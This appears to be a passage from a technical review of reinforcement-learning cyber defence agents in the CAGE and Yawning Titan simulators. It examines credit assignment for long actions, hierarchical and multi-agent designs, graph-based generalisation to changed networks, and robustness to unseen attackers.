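The usual formulas assume that an action's first consequences arrive one step later. When an action takes $d$ steps, the problem becomes a semi-Markov decision process. The standard solution, as Rice and colleagues describe it, is to discount and add up the rewards that arrive during the action and credit them to the decision that started it. The estimate for that decision then moves towards

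$$\sum_{j=0}^{d-1} \gamma^j r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^d V(s_{t+d})$$

For a five-step Restore, the value of the next state is discounted by $\gamma^5$, because the next decision comes five steps later.

KEEP, a graph-based defender that is one of only two CAGE 4 agents with public code and trained weights, handles long actions differently. Before each decision, its training program checks whether the defender is still busy. If so, the program records no decision and saves the rewards, then adds them to the reward for the defender's next decision. If a defender starts a Restore at step 10 and then chooses Analyse at step 15, the losses from steps 11 to 14 count against the Analyse, which could not have prevented them. They also count against the Restore, because its return includes the rewards of later decisions.

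The program also discounts once per decision instead of once per step. With a factor of 0.99, a penalty 50 steps away keeps 90 per cent of its weight if the defender spends those steps on ten Restores, but only 61 per cent if it takes fifty one-step actions. The agent's effective horizon therefore depends on which actions it chooses.

### Training KEEP with and without its busy check

Rice and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by training KEEP from scratch with and without the check. Without it, the program records every step as a separate decision with its own reward, and the policy keeps sending busy defenders instructions that the simulator discards. Each discarded Restore still reduces the reward by one point.

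The researchers repeated the comparison with four random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. For each seed, both versions started from the same weights and trained on the same series of simulated networks. Each training update used five 500-step episodes. After every hundred updates, they scored both versions on the same 100 episodes. The table gives the averages over the four seeds, scored with the check on for both versions so that penalties for discarded Restores could not explain the difference.

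| Training updates | Trained with the check | Trained without the check | Lead from training with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2,210.5 | −997.7 | −1,212.8 |
| 200 | −718.2 | −863.7 | 145.4 |
| 300 | −538.9 | −703.7 | 164.8 |
| 400 | −457.8 | −707.6 | 249.8 |

The version trained without the check was ahead in all four pairs after 100 updates, so a researcher who stopped there would have chosen the wrong method. By 200 updates it was behind in all four, and it stayed behind.

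The network, attacker and scoring were the same for both versions, so the gap comes from how the training program treated the steps when a defender was busy. That treatment determines three parts of credit assignment, namely which steps count as decisions, which decision receives the reward and how quickly later rewards lose weight. It also determines whether the policy is penalised for useless Restores during training. Rice and colleagues suggest that this immediate penalty may explain the fast start without the check, but their experiment cannot separate it from the other changes. They propose a third version, not yet trained, that keeps the check and credits rewards to the action that was running when they arrived. KEEP's own handling of these steps may therefore also be limiting its performance.

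With only four pairs, all would point the same way one time in eight even if the check made no difference. The comparison also covers only the first 400 updates, whereas training plateaus at about 2,000, according to a comment in KEEP's code. Rice and colleagues continued three of the runs with the check to that point, and these scored between −317 and −190, compared with −191 for the public weights. They did not continue the runs without the check, and those might have caught up.

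The check has a much simpler effect on a finished policy. Switching it off in the public version of KEEP lowered the score by about 100 points per episode. This is almost exactly the total penalty for the roughly 100 Restores per episode that the simulator then discarded.

### Hierarchical policies

A hierarchical policy splits decisions between two or more levels. An upper level picks a goal or a sub-policy (a smaller policy for one part of the job), and a lower level chooses the actions. In principle, this can shorten the horizon. If the upper level decides once every 25 steps, it makes 20 decisions in a CAGE 4 episode instead of 500. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a penalty at the end of the episode then keeps 82 per cent of its full weight when discounted back to the start.

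A hierarchy gets this benefit only if its upper level commits to each choice for many steps. Most early hierarchies in network defence were instead built to match a specialist to the attacker. The winner of the first CAGE challenge, described in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), had one PPO policy trained against B-line, another trained against Meander, and a controller, also trained with PPO, that chose between them. The combination did better than any of its parts, which surprised the researchers.

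Foley and colleagues developed this design for CAGE 2. Because the two attackers' first moves differ, the new controller uses the first four steps to identify the attacker, once per episode. They trained it with a reward of +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. They also wrote a one-line rule that identifies the attacker as Meander if it scans two different hosts in those four steps. So the only decision that lasted for the rest of the episode was a simple classification, and it depended on knowing the possible attackers in advance.

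Hierarchies of this kind, which specialise by attacker, did well in the CAGE 2 competition, which had two active attackers. Wolk and colleagues report that the winner, from Cardiff University, scored −54.57, and that the team behind the earlier winner took third to fifth place with scores between −57.05 and −57.46. But Wolk and colleagues' own ensemble, in which several PPO models vote on each action, came second with −57.14, so a hierarchy was not essential. They also entered a hierarchy that split up the action instead, with the upper policy choosing the type of action and the lower one choosing the host. It came fourteenth with −120.15, worse than the organisers' basic PPO agent at −95.47, though they thought more tuning might have helped.

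H-MARL, the other CAGE 4 defender with public code and weights, gives each of its five agents separate sub-policies for tasks such as investigating and recovering hosts. A master policy selects which sub-policy acts. While an agent is busy, a mask leaves Sleep as its only option. In H-MARL Meta, the master policy is also learned, whereas H-MARL Expert uses hand-written rules to select the sub-policy and trains only the sub-policies with PPO.

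Expert, the version with written rules, scores better than Meta, which was trained to learn the high-level strategy. Rice and colleagues cite published scores of −129.53 for Expert and −181.62 for Meta, and their own runs of Expert gave −131.34. Expert also scores about 60 points better than KEEP and restores machines less often, 37 times per episode compared with 77. In one run, on a measure devised by its developers, about 75 per cent of Expert's recovery actions were on machines that the attacker held. A similar count for KEEP gave 33 per cent. These results suggest that dividing the job into tasks helps, though KEEP and H-MARL differ in too many other ways to be sure. They do not show that DRL learned the high-level strategy, since Expert's strategy was written in advance and Meta did worse.

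*HC-MARL* (Qu, He and colleagues, 2026) models its hierarchy on a military chain of command. Seven agents each defend one subnet, and a commander at the top sends them priorities for different types of action. A three-level version adds three regional commanders in between. Lower levels report back through a transformer, a neural network that can combine any number of subordinates' reports into a fixed-length message. At each level, the priorities from above raise or lower the weight that the agent's own network gives to each action. A mask then adds expert knowledge, such as the rule that a defender should take a remove or restore action at once when it detects that an attacker has gained privileges on a host.

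The mask seems to matter more than the hierarchy. In the scores that Rice and colleagues quote from the published version, the three-level agent reaches −146.2 with the mask and −388.5 without it, which is far worse than the H-MARL baseline of −181.62 that it was reported to beat. The two-level agent scores −131.6, so the extra level did not help either. The baseline is also Meta instead of the stronger Expert, and the scenario normally has five defenders, not seven. Rice and colleagues found that the agent's published action counts include about 230 Restores per episode. If the score included the usual penalty for Restores, the penalties alone would exceed the agent's entire reported loss. No published test keeps the mask and removes the hierarchy, so what the hierarchy adds is unknown.

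In both H-MARL Expert and HC-MARL, people supplied the link between a warning sign and its later consequences. Given a rule to recover a host as soon as an attacker gains privileges on it, the network does not have to learn over thousands of episodes that leaving the host compromised would lead to the loss of a server. This is a sensible way to build a defender, but the defender's score is weak evidence that the network can learn such links itself.

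### Several defenders with one reward

With several defenders, the program has to divide credit between agents as well as over time. In CAGE 4, if users in one zone lose access to a server, the defender of another zone receives the same penalty, even if it did everything right. The defenders also learn at the same time, so each one's environment changes as the others change their behaviour.

One solution, used by KEEP, is to train the defenders independently and let the noise average out. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that KEEP's five separately trained agents came fifth in the CAGE 4 competition, ahead of every other entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. The competition's organisers thought that most of the other multi-agent learners failed because they could not adapt to networks that changed at random. KEEP's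 graph architecture allows it to adapt to such changes. The result shows that independently trained agents can do well, but it doesn't measure how much coordination would have added.

Another approach shares information during training but lets each defender act alone afterwards. QMix, a well-known example, learns an estimate $Q_i$ for each agent's own action and combines them into an estimate for the whole team, under the condition that

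$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{team}}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0$$

In QMix, an increase in one agent's estimate can never lower the team's. Each defender can therefore choose its own best action without consulting the others, and the combination is the best one for the team by QMix's estimate. This condition rules out some kinds of teamwork, such as cases where isolating a zone is right only if a neighbouring defender keeps its own zone open.

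*Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested cooperative learning on a nine-host network based on CAGE 2, with one agent defending five user machines and another defending four operational ones. According to Qu and colleagues, agents trained independently and agents trained with shared information both beat hand-written defenders. But Contractor (2024), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, objects that the agents in that study neither communicated nor visibly coordinated their actions. Their success may therefore not reflect cooperation, since two defenders can each do well on their own subnet without working together.

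In a thesis at the Royal Military College of Canada, Contractor therefore trained defenders to send messages as well as act, without defining what the messages meant. The method, differentiable inter-agent learning, treats the sender, message and receiver as parts of one large neural network during training. If the receiver makes a poor choice, the correction passes back through the message and changes what the sender will transmit next time. The sender learns directly from this correction instead of having to infer from a late team reward whether its message was useful. Contractor compared these agents with QMix and with the same agents without messages, and reports that they learned to warn each other and prevent attacks. The computer networks they defended were small, with at most three subnets.

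Qu and colleagues changed the reward instead. They found that a shared reward made learning unstable, so they gave each defender small bonuses, such as 0.2 points for a successful Analyse, decoy or Remove, and 0.5 for first discovering a suspicious process or connection in its area. The average reward improved by about 30 per cent, and the agents analysed hosts and placed decoys more often. The bonuses address both kinds of credit assignment because they arrive at once and go to the defender that earned them. But they also reward activity that may not help. An agent that only analysed hosts, at two steps per analysis, could complete 250 analyses in an episode and collect 50 points, before weighting, without removing any attackers. It is also unclear from the preprint whether the 30 per cent includes the bonuses, so it is uncertain how much the defence improved.

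### Episodes longer than those in training

The most direct test of long-horizon learning would be to train a defender on short episodes and run it on longer ones, keeping the network and attacker the same. Very few results of this kind exist. The first CAGE winner could defend "over varying lengths of time", but the competition set those lengths. Wolk and colleagues varied the episode length while training some of their agents, then tested them on the official lengths.

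Against B-line, their best ensemble lost about 0.115 points per step over both 30 and 100 steps, so its defence was about as effective in the longer episodes. Against Meander, the hierarchy that split each action into a type and a host lost 0.31 points per step over 30 steps and 0.58 over 100. A short test can overrate a defender when the attacker advances slowly.

KEEP may have passed an unplanned test of generalisation to longer episodes. Its paper describes training on 100-step episodes, while the official CAGE 4 evaluation uses 500-step episodes. But Rice and colleagues found that the public training program also uses 500 steps, and no record shows which setting produced the public weights.

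Most policies take only the current observation as input, so they can run indefinitely. But a longer episode can lead to situations that never came up in training, such as an attacker with footholds in several zones or a backlog of old alerts. An agent that can infer how much time is left may also have learned to stop restoring machines near the end of an episode, as the Restore example predicts. Although correct when the simulation is about to stop, this would be harmful on a network that keeps running.

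## Defending networks of a different shape or size

The policy is usually a fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It has separate weights for each position in a fixed list of hosts, so it cannot handle a change in the number of hosts.

### Adding an eleventh host

In Yawning Titan, the abstract British simulator from 2022, a defender may see two numbers for each host, one for how vulnerable it is and one for whether the attacker holds it. The defender can restore each host or make it less vulnerable. An MLP policy for ten hosts therefore needs 20 inputs and 20 outputs. An eleventh host adds two inputs and two outputs, and the policy has no weights for them.

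A designer can reserve spare inputs for extra hosts and fill them with zeros, so that the program can at least run on a larger network. But training adjusts each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so weights on inputs that were always zero keep their random starting values. If an agent trained on ten hosts encounters an eleventh, the new host's data pass through those random weights into the same units used to choose actions for the other ten.

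An MLP also performs worse when the same hosts are rearranged, because it applies what it learned about one host to another. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, tested this with the PPO design that won CAGE 2. When they shuffled the hosts, its average score over 100 steps against B-line fell from −13 to −699, about as bad as choosing actions at random. Against Meander, it fell from −16 to −521.

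Attacking agents have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained attackers on five versions of a network and tested them on a sixth. The versions differed only in their IP addresses, but agents that recognised hosts by their addresses did much worse on the sixth.

Training on varied networks does not solve the problem for an MLP, because the meaning of each input position changes between episodes. In CAGE 4, which changes the network for every run, *ACDZero* (2026) reports scores of −597 for PPO and −606 for deep Q-learning with fixed lists of inputs. It reports −193.68 for a graph-based policy, which is also KEEP's score on the competition leaderboard.

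### Reading the hosts as a set

One remedy is to apply the same weights to every host. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2024) treats each host as an entity with its own short list of features. A small shared network turns each host's features into a vector. Two transformer layers then update each vector with a weighted mixture of all the others, so that it also reflects the state of the other hosts.

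To choose a host, the policy compares a query vector $q$, which represents the defender, with a key vector $k_i$ for each host:

$$P(\text{host } i) = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad k_i = W_k h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the host's vector after the transformer layers, $W_k$ is a table of learned weights and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A separate output determines whether to restore the host or reduce its vulnerability. An eleventh host adds one more key and one more term to the sum, but no new weights.

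Symes Thompson and colleagues trained this policy with PPO for 10 million steps in Yawning Titan, on networks of 10, 20 or 40 hosts with random links. They compared it with an MLP policy, training each type three times for every setting. Both learned well on one fixed network. When the network changed in every episode, the transformer did just as well, but the MLP struggled to learn.

They then ran three of the transformer policies on 1,000 new networks of each size, without retraining. The score is the percentage of hosts free of the attacker, averaged over 100 steps. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets.

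| Trained on | Tested on 10 hosts | Tested on 20 hosts | Tested on 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hosts | 93.8 (1.5) | 96.3 (0.5) | 97.6 (0.2) |
| 20 hosts | 93.8 (1.2) | 96.2 (0.4) | 95.5 (0.3) |
| 40 hosts | 92.8 (7.7) | 96.3 (0.5) | 97.6 (0.2) |

The differences look small partly because the score is a percentage. On 40 hosts, a score of 97.6 means that the attacker holds about one host at a time, while the 95.5 scored by the policy trained on 20 hosts means nearly two. The policy trained on 40 hosts scored only 16 in at least one ten-host episode.

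This is good evidence that a transformer policy can handle a different number of hosts, but the task is easy. The attacker can compromise at most one host per step, the defender's observations always include which hosts are compromised, and restoring them carries no penalty. A rule that restores any compromised host might do about as well, but the study did not test one. The policy also does well without information about how the hosts connect, so a defender hardly needs that information here.

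### Passing messages along the links

A graph neural network does use the connections. Each host is a node, each link is an edge, and every node starts with a vector of features. In each layer, a node collects messages from its neighbours and updates its own vector. Sandoval, Mavroudis and colleagues (2025), in *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, give the general formula:

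$$x_u^{(\ell+1)} = \phi\left(x_u^{(\ell)},\ \bigoplus_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \psi(u,v)\right)$$

The vector of node $u$ at layer $\ell$ is $x_u^{(\ell)}$, and $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the set of the node's neighbours. The function $\psi$ computes the message from each neighbour. The operation $\bigoplus$ combines these messages regardless of their order, for example by taking their sum, average or maximum. The function $\phi$ combines the result with the node's own vector. Every node uses the same $\phi$ and $\psi$.

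For example, suppose an office computer connects to an enterprise server, which connects to an operational server. Each node holds one number, which starts at 1 if there is an alert and 0 if not. Each layer adds half the sum of the neighbours' numbers to the node's own. If only the office computer has an alert, the numbers start at 1, 0 and 0. They become 1, 0.5 and 0 after one layer, and 1.25, 1 and 0.25 after two. The operational server's number then reflects an alert two links away. Reflecting an alert three links away would require a third layer.

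The policy then scores the actions separately for each node. If $z_v$ is the final vector of node $v$ and $f_a$ is the shared function that scores action $a$, then

$$\pi(a, v) = \frac{\exp(f_a(z_v))}{\sum_{v'} \sum_{a'} \exp(f_{a'}(z_{v'}))}$$

The policy uses the same function to score each host, so an extra host adds another set of scores. Reordering the hosts cannot affect the policy's decisions because no weight is tied to a host's position.

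A change of size can still affect them. If there are ten hosts with ten actions each, and the best action scores 4 points above all the others, the policy chooses it 36 per cent of the time. With 20 hosts and the same lead, the policy chooses it only 22 per cent of the time, because there are twice as many alternatives. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring action avoids this effect, but some, such as KEEP, draw their actions at random according to their probabilities.

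### KEEP's graph and its tests

KEEP is the CAGE 4 version of the agent in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Its graph contains nodes for hosts, subnets, open ports and suspicious files. A decoy appears as a new port node marked as a decoy. The critic's input therefore shows a decoy as soon as the defender places it, unlike CAGE 2's 52-bit vector. To block or allow traffic, KEEP scores pairs of subnets by combining their two vectors.

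KEEP has only two message-passing layers, so a host's vector would normally contain information only from within two links. KEEP therefore adds a global vector that summarises the whole network, and attaches it to every host's vector before scoring the actions. The "naive" version omits this global vector.

The summary has to combine any number of hosts, and each method has a drawback. With an average, a single alert counts for less in a larger network: it gives 0.1 with ten hosts but 0.01 with 100. A sum keeps the alert at 1, but the total for ordinary features grows with the network. A maximum shows whether there is an alert but not how many there are. KEEP uses an average in the CAGE simulators and a maximum in Yawning Titan.

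KEEP's developers trained each policy in Yawning Titan for 5 million steps on a single random network, then ran it for ten episodes on each of 50 new networks of the same size. A score of 1 means the attacker never held a host.

| Policy | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of hosts | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.168 |
| Fixed list with a summary of the graph | 0.209 | 0.304 | 0.205 |
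| Graph network with a fixed order of hosts | 0.425 | −0.133 | −0.097 |
| Earlier graph agent, trained with DQN | 0.738 | −0.039 | −0.030 |
| Graph network, naive version | 0.268 | 0.544 | 0.931 |
| Graph network with global vector | 0.817 | 0.563 | 0.996 |

The reported margins of error are small, at most 0.036. The third row shows that message passing alone is not enough for a policy to work on new networks. That policy joins the hosts' vectors into one fixed list, so it fails as an MLP does. Scoring each host separately improves performance on new networks, although the naive version was hardly better than the fixed list on ten hosts.

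The developers suggest that training on 40 hosts gave the best results because a larger network contains more varied situations, which forces the agent to learn a more general policy. This is plausible because each host has its own neighbourhood, so 40 hosts provide 40 examples. But it doesn't explain why the version with the global vector did worse when trained on 20 hosts than on ten. Each policy was trained on only one network, so its result may also depend on which network that was.

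The developers next ran the 40-host policies on networks of other sizes, up to 100 hosts. The version with the global vector stayed nearly perfect up to 50 hosts, then declined faster than the naive version. This may be because a summary of the whole network changes more with network size than a view of nearby hosts does.

### Changing the CAGE 2 network

CAGE 2 is a harder test because the defender loses points for restoring a host and can't directly see where the attacker is. KEEP's developers trained on the standard 13-host network and then changed it. Shuffling all the hosts changed the scores of the two order-independent versions by less than 2 per cent. The fixed-order version's score fell to −1,951 across all the tests, compared with −1,999 for random actions.

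They also used the altered networks that Wolk and colleagues designed, including the one with extra attack paths. Their graph agents held up better than the earlier agents. But the graph agents received no information about the extra paths, so they cannot have succeeded by reading the new links from the graph.

Adding or removing a single host mostly had little effect, but removing an enterprise server made the naive version do worse, because it rarely defended the user machines and didn't switch to them when it should have. Both versions had difficulty with eight more user machines, and the one with the global vector lost more.

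Nyberg and Johnson brought message passing to CAGE 2 in 2024, but their agents coped less well than KEEP's with a change of network size. Ramamurthy and Dhir report scores for seven versions of their agent on networks of 10 to 16 hosts. The scores average about −27 on the size each version is named after, which is presumably the one it trained on, and about −71 on the other sizes. A graph network can run on a network of any size, but these agents lost more than twice as much on unfamiliar sizes. Shorter training may explain part of the contrast with KEEP, since these agents trained for 800,000 steps and KEEP's CAGE 2 agents trained for at least 10 million.

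Sandoval and colleagues ran a better-designed comparison, also on the CAGE 2 layout. They used graph attention, which weights each neighbour's message by its learned relevance. Their policy uses only three features per host: its subnet, its number of open ports and whether it has malicious files. They trained it on one network in 30-step episodes against Meander, then added and removed user machines. They also trained a local policy from scratch on each altered network to show how well an agent of the same design could do there.

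The transferred policy had a similar median score to the local ones, and the middle half of its scores covered a similar range. Its worst episodes were worse on the networks that differed most from the original. Sandoval and colleagues show these results only as a chart, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Even the trained policies sometimes let the attacker disrupt the operational server, and a policy that transfers well may still be a poor defender if it was mediocre on its original network.

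Their scores for the two actions that have no target, Sleep and Monitor, may also depend on network size, because the policy adds up a contribution from each host. If every host contributes 0.3 to Sleep's score, the total rises from 3 with ten hosts to 6 with 20. Other things being equal, that increase makes Sleep about 20 times as likely relative to any action on a single host.

They found another difficulty in the simulator itself, where connections that were not in the network's configuration appeared during episodes. A graph policy can still run when this happens, but the pattern of links it was trained to rely on is no longer accurate.

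### A summary of fixed size

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) presents Topological Extensions for Reinforcement Learning Agents (TERLA), which keeps an ordinary PPO policy but places a graph network before it and a set of rules after it. The graph network processes the hosts and subnets, then sums the hosts' vectors into a single summary of 70 numbers. The PPO policy reads this summary and chooses one of five actions: do nothing, analyse, remove, restore or place a decoy. The policy has 70 inputs and five outputs regardless of the number of hosts.

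The policy chooses only the action, and a hand-written rule chooses the host. The rule ranks hosts by their alerts, with those that have both a suspicious process and a suspicious connection at the top. It applies Analyse to the least compromised host and the other actions to the most compromised one. This makes learning easier, but the agent cannot protect an important server before a less important machine with more alerts. It also cannot block traffic.

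Dudman and Bull trained each type of agent for about a million steps in CAGE 4 and tested it over 100 episodes.

| Defender | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No action | −6,650 | 1,420 |
| PPO with TERLA's training changes only | −6,300 | 940 |
| Random actions | −5,150 | 1,049 |
| Ordinary PPO | −2,825 | 912 |
| Five separate TERLA agents | −2,773 | 917 |
| One TERLA agent used in all five positions | −2,048 | 799 |

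The training changes in the second row are a separate reward for each defender's own area and a pause in decisions while an action is running. They did not help ordinary PPO, so TERLA's performance depends on the other parts. But no test kept the rule for choosing hosts while removing the graph network, so the results don't show how much it contributes.

The single agent did best, and it could learn from the experience of all five positions. It defends four single zones and the three-zone headquarters with the same weights, which an ordinary PPO policy cannot do without padding. Because it trained in those same positions, this is not a zero-shot test on unfamiliar networks. Its losses are about ten times KEEP's. The PPO baseline is much weaker than the one in *ACDZero*, perhaps partly because it trained for about 2,000 episodes instead of 50,000, but scores from different CAGE 4 studies are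 hard to compare.

### One continuous space for many networks

General autonomous cybersecurity defence (GACD) is the most elaborate of these methods. Ramamurthy and Dhir start by mapping each state of a network to a point in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. States of the same network form a cluster, with gaps between clusters. If the network changes, its new state may fall into a gap where the policy has not been trained.

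To close the gaps, they use optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. They take a cube $\Omega$ with a uniform distribution $\mu$ and divide it into cells, one for each recorded network state. The volume of each cell has to match that state's share of the data. Among all such assignments $\tau$, they look for the cheapest:

$$\tau^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\tau} \int_{\Omega} c(x, \tau(x))\, d\mu(x)$$

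The cost $c$ is a distance between graphs that reflects both the hosts' features and the links. The cells fill the cube, and a further step smooths the jumps between them. A small neural network maps each new observation to a position in the cube, and a PPO policy uses that position to choose a host and then an action.

This places every network near similar ones, but it does not give the policy experience of the networks in between. Two similar networks can also need different responses, for example if one has an extra link straight to the operational server.

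Ramamurthy and Dhir built three versions, one with ordinary message passing and two with a graph transformer. In the third version, they trained the transformer in advance to represent networks, then kept it fixed while PPO learned to defend them. They trained all three on variants of CAGE 2 from a program that randomly chooses the number of subnets and hosts.

The strongest zero-shot result comes from a comparison of network designs, in which a version trained on 32 networks scored −18 on 50 randomly sampled ones, with a standard deviation of 10. But the main results give −98 for the same type of agent with 32 networks, and the paper does not explain the difference. GACD also averaged −17 on Nyberg and Johnson's seven networks and beat all their agents, but it had received further training on those seven networks, so this result is not zero-shot.

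They also ran GACD on a network of 1,000 hosts, where it scored −2 against Meander and −51 against B-line. Those scores are probably good largely because of how the attackers behave. Meander, for example, can't take all 100 hosts of a subnet in 100 steps, so it never reaches the next one. Without the score of a defender that does nothing, it is impossible to tell how much GACD helped.

### Changes in wiring, size and kind

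| Test | Trained on | Tested on | Kept the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Yawning Titan | New random networks of one size | New wiring; 10, 20 or 40 hosts | Host features, two actions, attacker |
| KEEP's design, Yawning Titan | One random network | New wiring; up to 100 hosts | Host features, actions, attacker |
| KEEP's design, CAGE 2 | The standard network | New order, extra paths, hosts added or removed | Three subnets, kinds of host, actions |
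| Sandoval and colleagues, CAGE 2 layout | One network | User machines added or removed | Three subnets, kinds of host, actions, attacker |
| TERLA, CAGE 4 | Five defended areas | The same areas with new numbers of hosts | Zones, kinds of host, actions, attacker |
| GACD, CAGE 2 variants | 4 to 1,024 generated networks | Mostly the training networks | Kinds of host, actions |

Researchers have tested changes in network size more thoroughly than changes in how machines are linked. The clearest tests of new links are in Yawning Titan, where links are random, but a policy with no information about them still does well. The CAGE 2 tests keep the same three subnets, and an attacker still has to get from the user machines to the operational server. Sandoval and colleagues mention an earlier Yawning Titan study in which adding links moderately reduced performance. They also cite theoretical work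 showing that graph neural networks may fail on larger graphs if the neighbourhoods differ from those in training.

None of these studies tests a new kind of host, service or action, and sharing weights between hosts doesn't prepare an agent for one. KEEP, for example, has a separate input for each operating system version. A version absent from training would use an input whose weights were never trained, just like the spare position for an eleventh host. A new action needs a new output, and the policy has to learn when to use it. Adding ten laptops of a familiar type is therefore a much easier change for such an agent than adding a company's first cloud server.

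All the results in the table come from simulators, but *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) evaluates agents of this general type on a cyber range, a realistic practice network.

### Whether more training networks help

The evidence for training on as many networks as possible is mixed. KEEP's design did very well in Yawning Titan after training on a single 40-host network. Symes Thompson and colleagues changed the network in every episode and also got good results, but they did not test whether their policies trained on fixed networks worked on new ones. The two studies used different rules and scores, so comparing them doesn't show which way of training is better.

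Rice and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They found that KEEP's public training program starts every episode from the same network layout, even though CAGE 4 can use a new one each time. They trained one agent on a single layout and another on varying layouts, then scored both on the same 100 test episodes.

| Training updates | One layout | Fresh layouts |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | −458 | −483 |
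| 800 | −306 | −336 |
| 1,200 | −353 | −371 |
| 1,600 | −312 | −360 |
| 2,000, average of four evaluations | −387 | −317 |

The agent trained on fresh layouts scored lower than the agent trained on a single layout at every checkpoint except the last, where it scored 70 points higher. Scores changed by similar amounts between checkpoints, and the comparison covers only one random seed, so it does not establish which training method is better. It shows that an agent trained on one layout can defend varied CAGE 4 networks about as well as one trained on many, at least for most of its training. This would be very unlikely with an MLP.

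GACD's results seem to suggest that more networks make an agent worse. Ramamurthy and Dhir trained it on between 4 and 1,024 networks.

| Training networks | Average episodes per network | Message-passing version | Pre-trained transformer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,000 | −36 | −34 |
| 16 | 1,250 | −58 | −53 |
| 64 | 313 | −394 | −29 |
| 128 | 156 | −431 | −48 |
| 256 | 78 | −813 | −132 |
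| 1,024 | 20 | −876 | −178 |

These scores measure how well one policy can learn many networks, not how well it handles new ones. The second column is calculated from the stated total of about 20,000 episodes, assuming that total applied to every run. With 1,024 networks, the agent practised on each about 20 times, so some decline is to be expected. The better version coped with up to 128 networks, which suggests that a good way of representing networks lets experience on one help with another. Nobody has yet tested how the number of training networks affects performance on new ones while keeping the practice on each training network constant.

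### What generality costs

The performance lost to generality is the gap in score between a general agent and a specialist trained on the test network. On the standard CAGE 2 network, this gap is small for KEEP. The winning specialist scored −54.57 in total, KEEP's fixed-order graph version −57.30, the version with the global vector −60.14 and the naive version −62.08. The version with the global vector therefore lost 10 per cent more than the winner and 5 per cent more than the fixed-order version, but it still works when the list of hosts changes.

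GACD falls further behind the specialist. Against B-line, GACD scored −42 and the specialist scored −13. The gap was smaller against Meander, where GACD scored −20 and the specialist scored −16. Part of the gap comes from handling two attackers, because one GACD agent faced both while each attacker had its own specialist. Ramamurthy and Dhir also say that GACD needs three to ten times as much training as other leading agents.

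In a test where the network changed halfway through an episode, a message-passing version of GACD trained on both networks had an average loss per step of 0.71 at step 50 and 1.20 at step 100. By the end, an ordinary PPO agent trained only on the first network was losing 2.84 per step, while a second PPO agent trained on the new network lost 0.59. GACD lost much less than the first PPO agent but about twice as much as the second. Nyberg and Johnson's simpler graph agent lost 1.07, slightly less than GACD.

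For an organisation whose network keeps changing, the most useful figure is the gap between a general agent and a specialist on a network that the general agent has never seen. Only Sandoval and colleagues set out to measure this, and they found a small gap, though both policies performed only modestly. Nyberg and Johnson's results suggest a much larger gap, with an agent trained on a network of another size scoring about −71, compared with −27 for one trained on the right size. KEEP's developers measured only how much their agents' scores changed from those on the original network. The agents' difficulty with eight extra machines could mean that the policy transferred badly, or that a larger network is harder for any defender. Training a specialist on the larger network would distinguish the two.

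## Facing attackers not seen in training

The attacker can change even when the network stays the same as in training. Kiely and colleagues say the CAGE Challenges aim for a defender that can counter many attackers, but CAGE 2 has only two active attackers and CAGE 4 has one standard type. A defender can therefore score well on either challenge without learning to handle any other attacker.

### How a policy learns the script

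For the defender, the attacker is part of the environment. Let $\mu(b \mid s)$ be the probability that the attacker takes action $b$ in state $s$. The defender then experiences these transition probabilities:

$$P_\mu(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \mu(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The simulator's rules, $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$, are the same for every attacker, but the defender learns only from the sum, which changes with $\mu$. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) makes the attacker's program an explicit input to the transition function and notes that existing benchmarks keep this program fixed.

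Suppose an attacker controls an office computer and will next attack one of two servers. The defender has time to place only one decoy. If the scripted attacker used in training chooses server 1 nine times in ten, the best policy is to always put the decoy there, which stops 90 per cent of the attacks. The same policy stops only 10 per cent when the attacker has the opposite preference. More training against the original script would only reinforce this policy, because it is the right answer to the training problem.

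A comparison by Wolk and colleagues suggests that CAGE 2 defenders learn to predict a scripted attacker's moves. They trained a reference defender that received accurate information about every host and knew which attacker it faced. Over 100 steps against Meander, this defender scored −15.18, better than the −19.45 of their best ordinary agent. Against B-line it scored −14.94, worse than the ordinary agent's −11.50. Wolk and colleagues attribute the B-line result to the attacker's fixed path, which lets a defender anticipate its moves without seeing them. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the reference defender used mostly default settings while the ordinary agent combined the votes of 37 models.

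The standard attacker in CAGE 4 chooses its moves at random, with probabilities that never change. A defender therefore has no fixed path to memorise, but it can learn how fast the attacker usually advances and how often it does damage.

### Early tests with new attackers

The modified Meander attacker in Wolk and colleagues' 2022 study wastes turns on machines it already holds, but it can also retake machines the defender has cleaned, which the original Meander seldom does. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

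| Defender | Meander | Modified Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Five ensembles voting together | −19.45 | −26.83 |
| One ensemble of seven policies | −19.81 | −26.34 |
| One policy trained on a sequence of settings | −18.24 | −24.68 |
| Similar training, with a learned representation of actions | −24.31 | −26.95 |
| One policy trained on both attackers equally | −22.82 | −37.54 |
| Hierarchy that chooses an action, then a host | −57.89 | −42.08 |
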